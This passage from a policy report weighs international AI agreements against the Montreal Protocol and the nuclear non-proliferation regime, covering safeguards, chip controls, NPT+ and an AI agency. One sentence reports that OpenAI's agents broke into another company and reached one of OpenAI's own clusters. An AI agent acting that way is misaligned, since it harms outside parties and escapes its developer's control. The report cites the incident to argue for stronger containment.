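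All three options would preserve many of AI's civilian benefits. None would give a country the edge over its rival that armed forces want from frontier AI. But if both sides accepted the same limits, neither would need that edge to keep up, and each would mainly need to know that the other was complying. Nuclear weapons might serve as the military substitute for frontier AI, as they did for biological weapons. The United States and China can already deter a major attack without better AI, unless AI lets one of them find the other's missile submarines or disable its command systems.

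*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international laboratory do the most advanced AI work while most other development continues. It cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. The comparison is weak because DuPont could sell the replacements itself, while OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to leave their most valuable research to that laboratory.

### Gains from acting alone

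The United States benefited from cutting CFCs regardless of what other countries did. Some AI precautions would also benefit a country that adopted them alone. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another American company, and the activity also reached one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The United States would therefore benefit from requiring stronger containment even if China did nothing.

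It is much less clear that a state would gain by limiting its AI capabilities alone, because it could fall behind its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that national standards work less well when countries gain by cutting corners. A treaty could therefore start with security and testing rules that each country has reason to adopt anyway, though these would not slow the AI race.

### Limits that tighten

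An AI agreement might adapt the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits as a falling cap on the compute used to train one model, or on a country's total. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier compute, enforced by random audits and rising penalties. If auditors catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed ten times what a company gains by cheating. Such fines could work within a country, but nobody can impose them on the United States or China.

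Compute is also a less stable measure than tonnes of CFC-11. A tonne destroys about as much ozone this year as last, but better methods let developers train a stronger model with the same compute. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

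They would also have to act quickly. The ozone adjustments of November 1992 took ten months to come into force. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double once or twice in ten months. A faster vote might solve this, but the United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them. A possible compromise, based on the ozone treaty's double majority, is to require the support of both the leading AI states and the rest for any change.

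### Trade measures and chips

In the earlier ozone example, a country saved 2 by staying out and lost 0.5 for each member that banned trade with it, so joining was better once there were more than four members. If an AI lead is worth 10, staying out of an agreement with *n* members is worth 10 − 0.5*n* compared with joining. With the same penalties, joining would be better only once there were more than twenty members.

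Cutting off access to advanced chips could make the penalty much larger. If it lowers an outsider's payoff by 8, staying out is worth only 10 − 8 − 0.5*n*, and the threshold falls back to four members. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could impose much of this penalty themselves, because outsiders depend on Nvidia, ASML and TSMC. But the threat would not work well against the United States, and it would weaken as China learned to make better chips, just as CFC bans were less effective against countries that could make their own.

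A more serious problem is that China has no treaty it could join, or set of AI limits it could accept, to end American chip controls. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans did not apply to countries that joined or proved that they obeyed its limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the chip controls as a largely unilateral form of nonproliferation. To Beijing, the controls look like containment, an attempt to keep China weak whatever it does.

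To turn its export controls on chips into a Montreal-style trade measure, the United States would have to promise chips to any country, including China, that accepted the treaty's limits and inspections. It would lose part of the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The offer makes sense only if the United States values Chinese restraint more than that part of its lead.

### Payment to poorer countries

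The Multilateral Fund mattered because China and India could have expanded CFC production outside the treaty. Most developing countries are far from being able to build frontier AI, so their absence from an AI agreement would do less immediate damage, though they might still host data centres for companies trying to escape the rules. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which could help pay for computing and training. Governments could also offer access to advanced models over the internet without sharing the weights.

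China would not fit in the developing-country group of an AI agreement. The Montreal Protocol gave China ten extra years to comply, but getting Congress to accept a similar extension for AI would be very hard. China signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, without having to cut its emissions, which caused a backlash in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill called the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

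China's position can change, however. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many climate campaigners saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets for years. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. It has more reason to support a switch to clean energy when its companies sell the substitute for fossil fuels, and it might have more reason to support safer AI if its companies sold that too.

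### A framework convention for AI

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention that would set shared aims and procedures, with separate protocols for particular problems. It would cover the distribution of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Their public safety protocol sorts AI into four levels:

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Low** | No internationally coordinated regulation |
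| **Higher** | Licences based on common safety standards |
| **Very high** | Development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| **Extreme** | No development until sufficient safety measures exist |

A council would make political decisions on the advice of a scientific commission, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A core group of countries could start the protocol, but it should eventually cover every country.

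The best argument for a vague first treaty is that it gives governments somewhere to negotiate when a shock comes. When scientists reported the ozone hole, the Vienna Convention was two months old and governments already planned to negotiate a protocol. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no country has left the ozone agreements, although they allow withdrawal after four years.

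The main argument against starting with a weak treaty is the climate convention of 1992, whose Kyoto Protocol the United States never ratified. A weak treaty may let leaders claim progress while they put off decisions. This approach also takes time. The ozone talks lasted more than five and a half years, from the first work on the convention to the signing of the protocol. Even if the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would double more than nine times in that period.

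Cass-Beggs and colleagues partly avoid this delay by asking governments to adopt the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible. But under their protocol, the United States and China would have to move some of their most advanced work into a joint laboratory, a far greater sacrifice than the ozone treaty required.

A smaller first step would be to require governments to meet. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX. Guterres drew attention to a call for governments to explore an institution that could convene them when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The United States and China could accept a requirement to meet without giving up any chips or models. If the convention also set a date for the first protocol, it would be harder for them to keep talking for years without agreeing on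 limits.

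## What does the nuclear nonproliferation regime do, and how well has it worked?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms. In 1968 the two governments, still enemies, presented a treaty they had drafted together, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required much less of both than the 1946 plan had.

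### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began with a March 1946 report by a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. Their advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed inspectors alone could not stop a government from misusing its own nuclear plants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

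President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch proposed leaving mining to private companies, punishing violators swiftly and abolishing the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted Soviet uranium to be surveyed at the start and the United States to hand over its bombs at the end. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and violators would face penalties only under their own country's laws.

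In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Every possible order of steps favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted them to give up both before he decided whether to continue. Inspection was another obstacle, because any scheme thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers.

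The American and Soviet governments also had little interest in the plan. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin was committed to building his own. Baruch spent months arguing over the veto, although Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

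Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They add that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

### How two enemies wrote a treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, was far more modest than Baruch's authority. Governments kept their nuclear plants, while the agency promoted civilian nuclear power and checked that countries did not use what they received to make weapons.

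From 1958 Ireland campaigned at the UN for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution asking nuclear states not to transfer weapons to others and other states not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China tested one in 1964.

West Germany was the main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several member countries. The Soviet Union feared that the fleet would put German officers close to a nuclear trigger and refused any treaty that allowed it. President Johnson let the plan lapse, and in late 1966 the negotiators settled on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States also stationed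 nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in wartime. It argued that this was legal because American troops guarded the bombs in peacetime, and the Soviet negotiators did not challenge this.

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because several West European countries already had a joint inspectorate and did not want to replace it. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a duty to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The US Senate delayed its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks later, but approved the treaty in March 1969. It took effect a year later.

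Some scholars see the regime as a cartel, in which the strong force everyone else to go without nuclear weapons, and others see it as a bargain that most states accept willingly. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that it needed both coercion and willing compliance. The superpowers had to work together to coerce the states that resisted, and they could do so only because most states complied without coercion. Both superpowers had learned that allies with their own bombs were harder to manage, after China broke with Moscow and France left NATO's military command.

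South Africa shows how the collusion worked. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and both pressed South Africa to stop. Coe and Vaynman also find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. But the superpowers did not always enforce nonproliferation. In the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's weapons programme because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

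The Nonproliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither superpower had to scrap a warhead or admit an inspector, so they could agree to it while trusting each other very little. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that confidence-building works, even though it followed the hotline and the test ban of 1963.

### The bargain, article by article

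| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| **I** | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. |
| **II** | All other members may not receive, make or seek help in making them. |
| **III** | Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Exporters may supply such states only under safeguards. |
| **IV** | All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and should share the technology. |
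| **VI** | All members must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. |
| **VIII** | Members may amend the treaty and can hold a review conference every five years. |
| **IX** | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. |
| **X** | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. |

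Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines nuclear-weapon states in a way that includes only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country must join as a state without nuclear weapons. An Argentine critic called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

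People disagree about which part of the bargain holds the treaty together. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at review conferences, traces the disarmament article to a common belief in the 1960s that other countries would not stay unarmed forever while five kept the bomb. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, treats disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy as diplomatic additions. In this view, a country gives up the bomb mainly because it expects its neighbours to do the same, and the nuclear powers support the treaty because it keeps their number small.

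The treaty's survival favours SWP's reading. Almost no country has left, even though the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons after more than half a century. A country whose neighbours have no nuclear weapons faces a choice that resembles the assurance problem. It would rather go without them as long as its neighbours do, so it needs a way to know that they have none.

### How safeguards work

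Safeguards are meant to provide that knowledge. They work in four steps:

1. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each plant is designed.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, much as a bank does of money. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If it can find only 117 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for".
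3. Between visits, the agency's seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and its cameras record movements of material.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's records, then count, weigh and sample the material themselves.

Small discrepancies are normal because no measurement is exact. To decide which losses matter, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. How soon the agency aims to detect a loss depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

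| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium** | 8 kg | Within one month |
| **Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235)** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| **Plutonium in spent reactor fuel** | 8 kg | Within three months |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Critics consider these amounts too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Large plants are also hard to check by accounting alone. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore checks inventories more often at such plants and relies more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

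According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's paper *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a nonproliferation treaty depends on detecting serious violations, detecting them in time, and responding to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can do the first two, but it has no means of punishing violators. Its board of 35 governments can declare that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

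Iraq exposed a different gap, because inspectors were there to check what it declared and had little means of looking for what it left out. Iraq had joined the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly accounted for its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at the same research centre they had been visiting.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. Joining is voluntary. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through ABACC,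 have not joined.

### The suppliers

A country that wants a nuclear bomb usually needs to buy something from abroad. In 1971 exporting states began meeting in the Zangger Committee to agree which equipment Article III of the treaty covered. Three years later India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

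The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines list what members should not sell without safeguards. In 1992 the members extended the controls to goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as some machine tools. They also agreed to refuse major nuclear exports to any country that did not have safeguards on all its nuclear material, except the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty. The group has 48 members and makes decisions by consensus, and only member governments can enforce its guidelines.

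Export controls make a bomb more expensive and slower to build, but not impossible. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of middlemen until it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its own export rule. This gave a country outside the Nonproliferation Treaty much of what members had received for forgoing nuclear weapons.

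### Who gave up the bomb, and who did not

More than 20 states have considered getting nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970, according to SWP, and of these only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies its arsenal, probably built its first bombs before 1970. Together with the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, that makes nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than the 25 Kennedy warned were possible.

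South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then went through its production records to check that no material was missing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia in the 1990s. Libya gave up its programme in 2003. South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under pressure from the United States, which also protected them, so the treaty deserves only part of the credit.

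Some of these countries later had reason for regret. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders but broke that promise in 2014 and 2022. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011.

North Korea is the regime's clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It froze its reactor in 1994 under a deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed in 2002. It then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no other country has left and that none has built a bomb while under the treaty and its safeguards. But North Korea gained much of its expertise and some of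 its plutonium as a member, and other governments failed to stop it even though inspectors caught it early.

### Iran after the strikes

A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%, a short step from the 90% typically used in weapons. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

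The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

Before the 2025 strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where the enriched uranium is. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site.

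The IAEA is particularly worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared last year but has never let inspectors enter, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

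The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted the uranium to weapons, but it can no longer tell whether Iran has. Safeguards had given the world a fairly exact figure for Iran's stockpile until the week the bombing started, so detection worked much better than the response. Other governments may also notice that Iran was attacked while still in the treaty, whereas North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and was not attacked.

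### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Few countries have nuclear weapons, but that doesn't prove the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the reason, because countries choose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons have the least to lose by joining.

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can be very misleading. If 20 out of 100 countries wanted the bomb, a treaty that changed nobody's mind might still attract 70 of the 80 uninterested countries and 5 of the 20 that wanted it. Then 5 of the 75 members would want the bomb, or about 7%, compared with 15 of the 25 outsiders, or 60%. The treaty would appear to cut the demand for nuclear weapons to a ninth, even though it had no effect on demand.

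Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They treated each country in each year as a separate case. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. If the matching works, membership is the main remaining difference between the two groups.

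They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14%. If those rates stayed constant for 20 years, about 75% of non-members would pursue them in that time, compared with about 20% of members.

Researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. Two countries may look identical in the data although only one has a leader who secretly wants the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Secrecy also makes the data uncertain, since historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. Of 13 earlier or related statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

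CSIS considers their study the best statistical evidence available but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that comparing members with non-members would miss part of what the regime achieved if the superpowers also pressed countries outside the treaty to stay unarmed, as they did with South Africa in 1977. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, but the percentages make the size of the effect look much more certain than it is.

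### The 2026 review conference and the end of New START

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. From 27 April to 22 May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York and failed to agree on a final document, as also happened in 2015 and 2022. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew his eight-page draft without a vote. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

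Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". SWP thinks this gives the conferences too much weight, since delegates used their closing speeches to support the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting a single regional dispute decide the outcome.

NPT conferences work by consensus, so any member can block the final text, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. Governments have therefore strengthened the nuclear regime mostly outside these conferences, through the Additional Protocol and the suppliers' guidelines, which bind only the countries that accept them.

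New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. On-site inspections had already ended in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Treaties had limited these forces for most of the time since 1972. The two countries held about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and China is building up its arsenal quickly.

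This makes the disarmament article look emptier than ever to countries that gave up the bomb. SWP still expects the treaty to survive without limits on the big arsenals. It worries more about Russia and China using nuclear threats to shield wars of conquest, and about American allies losing faith in US protection. Politicians in Poland, Germany, South Korea and elsewhere have begun to discuss nuclear options, but SWP finds no sign that any of these governments has decided to build a bomb.

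The final draft in New York dropped an earlier call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The next review conference is due in 2031.

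## Would the nonproliferation bargain suit AI?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members agreed to go without them in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. An AI version would leave frontier AI with the countries that already have it, chiefly the United States and China, and compensate the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the most feasible kind of international agreement on advanced AI, but warn that it won't be enough if the countries that keep the technology go on racing each other.

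### Who would the haves be?

The nuclear treaty's cut-off date settled which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states. Frontier AI has no equivalent date, because the frontier moves. If an AI treaty drew the line at a fixed level of capability, more countries would cross it each year as training got cheaper. If the line rose with the frontier, the treaty would stop restricting models that its members had considered dangerous a year or two earlier.

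Companies own most frontier models, but the US government has begun to decide who may use them. Accascina (2026) recounts in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that an export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared it for about a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions. European officials complained about depending on Washington, and their countries were already have-nots without the compensation that a treaty would offer.

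China's position is harder to settle. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads in 1968 and could join the nuclear treaty as an equal. American chip controls treat China as a have-not, so Washington would have to accept it as a have before the two could run a nonproliferation regime together. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both countries. A nonproliferation agreement might suit Beijing better than a slowdown because it would leave China free to catch up.

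### What would the have-nots get?

The easiest thing to offer is access to the models over the internet, while the developer keeps the weights. A customer country would get most of the economic benefit straight away. However, the supplier can cut off access overnight, as happened with Anthropic's model, whereas a reactor keeps running after a quarrel with its supplier, at least until the fuel runs out. A have-not would therefore want a treaty that limits the grounds for cutting it off, or a choice of suppliers from rival countries.

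Some countries would rather have their own data centres. The haves could hesitate to sell them chips, because the chips that run today's models can also train new ones. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed making chips that can only run existing models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher in the group, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips would restrict some operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also set them to run only approved models. The researchers want the chips as part of a ten-year worldwide halt to frontier training, but the chips might also suit a nonproliferation bargain. They would resemble low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but can't make a bomb without further enrichment.

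The haves would give up less by offering safety testing. British and American government institutes already test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He thinks companies would cooperate because they could cite the results as a credential. The testers would have to withhold some details, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would also help attackers.

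Countries that could never afford to train a frontier model would give up little by accepting such terms. It would be harder to persuade France, whose company Mistral builds general-purpose models, or other countries that hope to have a leading developer, because they would be giving up an industry as well as a possible weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a formal guarantee of shared benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race. They add that these states may also need promises of protection, as many countries did before they gave up on building a nuclear bomb.

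Half-measures could make matters worse, because a country that has fewer chips but still feels threatened may skip safety work to keep up. The leading companies might also undermine the bargain, because they would lose foreign customers. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sensitive exports to communist countries through a strict committee called CoCom. Once the threat faded, they replaced it with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

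### The argument for "NPT+"

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version "NPT+": a nonproliferation regime, norms of use among the few countries that keep the technology, and compensation for the others. They reach it in roughly these steps:

1. Advanced AI could shift the balance of power between states. Professional norms and national standards can't contain that competition, because governments will cut corners or exempt their own armed forces.
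2. Major powers have not clearly accepted limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.
3. They have accepted nonproliferation, because it protects their lead. They can also begin without the consent of the countries they exclude, as the United States did with its chip controls.
4. Cheating matters less under nonproliferation, since the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.
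5. Monitoring is less intrusive. Governments can watch goods crossing borders instead of inspecting each other's laboratories, and they have few suspects when something goes wrong.
6. Nonproliferation may therefore be the necessary foundation for governing AI.

The fourth step is the weakest for AI because it rests on the assumption that a newcomer's weapons matter mainly for their effect on the great powers. If a model could help a small group start an epidemic, the tenth owner could do as much harm as the first. That is a good reason to want nonproliferation, but it also means that one failure could be disastrous. The fifth step works better for chips than for models, because models can be sent abroad electronically without going through customs.

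Even if every step is right, NPT+ leaves the leaders free to race. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the incentive to take risks levels off, as it did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, and they could agree to limits. The same might happen with AI if developers learn to build systems that reliably do what their makers intend. The leaders would then have little reason to choose a riskier design for a modest gain.

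If countries still consider each advance worth the risk, having fewer of them in the race only slows the accumulation of risk. Suppose that every new generation of models carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and that each racing country trains two generations a year. With ten countries racing, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With two, it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. But over ten years those two countries would train 40 generations, and the chance would reach about 55%. These numbers are invented, and the risk might fall as engineers learn, but the example shows how a nonproliferation treaty could keep the number of racing countries small and still not prevent a disaster.

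### How long would a monopoly last?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the lag in AI is only months. In late 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates depend on released models' test scores. The true gap could be longer, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests and companies don't release all their models.

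A dangerous capability that appears first in a closed American model may soon be free to download. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, writes that American officials are considering whether to restrict open models and give only trusted partners access to frontier ones. Theft could shorten the lag further. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies.

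The short lag also reduces what the haves can offer. If frontier models are worth 10 points a year to a country and free models a few months behind are worth 8, the country gains only 2 points by joining the treaty. It will refuse if the treaty's restrictions do it more than 2 points of harm. If the haves stopped their companies from publishing new weights, outsiders would have only ageing models. Once those were worth only 3 points, joining would gain the country 7.

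An AI nonproliferation treaty would therefore probably have to ban the release of the most capable open models. The nuclear powers never faced this problem, because no one was distributing nuclear weapons freely. Developers around the world already build products on open models and would lose access to the best new ones. China would have to restrain companies such as DeepSeek, which win users by publishing their models' weights. A ban would lengthen the lag but not make it permanent, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year.

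### Verified limits or a single laboratory

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider two alternatives that would also restrain the leaders. One is verified limits, under which all countries would stop at an agreed level of development and let others check. This would work only if the time to discover cheating plus the time to respond were shorter than the time a cheater needs for breakout. If discovery took three months and a response took four, the treaty would protect its members only if breakout took more than seven months.

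Verified limits are easiest to agree on before any country is far ahead, because a country with a big lead has little reason to give it up. But limits could also tempt countries to cheat, since holding rivals close together might leave several of them one step from a breakthrough.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, where they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they contend that rules can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The argument depends on both claims, because in an assurance problem a state that can't check on its rival may still race. If both claims are right, the United States and China need not settle for a treaty that restrains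 only other countries.

The other alternative is an international monopoly, in which one body develops the most advanced AI for everyone, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy. Inspectors would have less to do, because they would need to check that nobody else had enough chips to train such a system, but not whether each country's training runs were permitted. Engineers might also be able to build computers that start a training run only when several governments have each entered a key. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it if the others took it over.

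That precaution would do nothing about a copy of the weights that someone had already taken. Whoever captured the laboratory could also gain enormous power, and poorer countries would hesitate to trust rich ones with it. The United States and China would have to believe that their shared danger outweighed these problems. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim to know which option would work best. They rate NPT+ as the most feasible mainly because many of the relevant countries already belong to the club and would keep their position.

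### An "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. Proposals for an AI equivalent differ widely in the powers they would give it. Accascina wants the United Nations to have technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with strict oversight above a threshold of computing power. A network of national safety institutes would audit the models and the developers' security, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on superintelligence would require an international agency to approve certain training runs in advance. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead unless the agency extends the deadline.

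The last two bodies would be much more powerful than the IAEA, which reports violations but can't shut down a reactor. The IAEA's safeguards also apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would inspect countries with no frontier AI and leave the United States and China largely alone, which is the reverse of what most supporters want.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better precedent in this respect, because its inspectors apply the same rules to all members. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that employs those inspectors, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. They point out that the world has governed risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and argue that it must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026).

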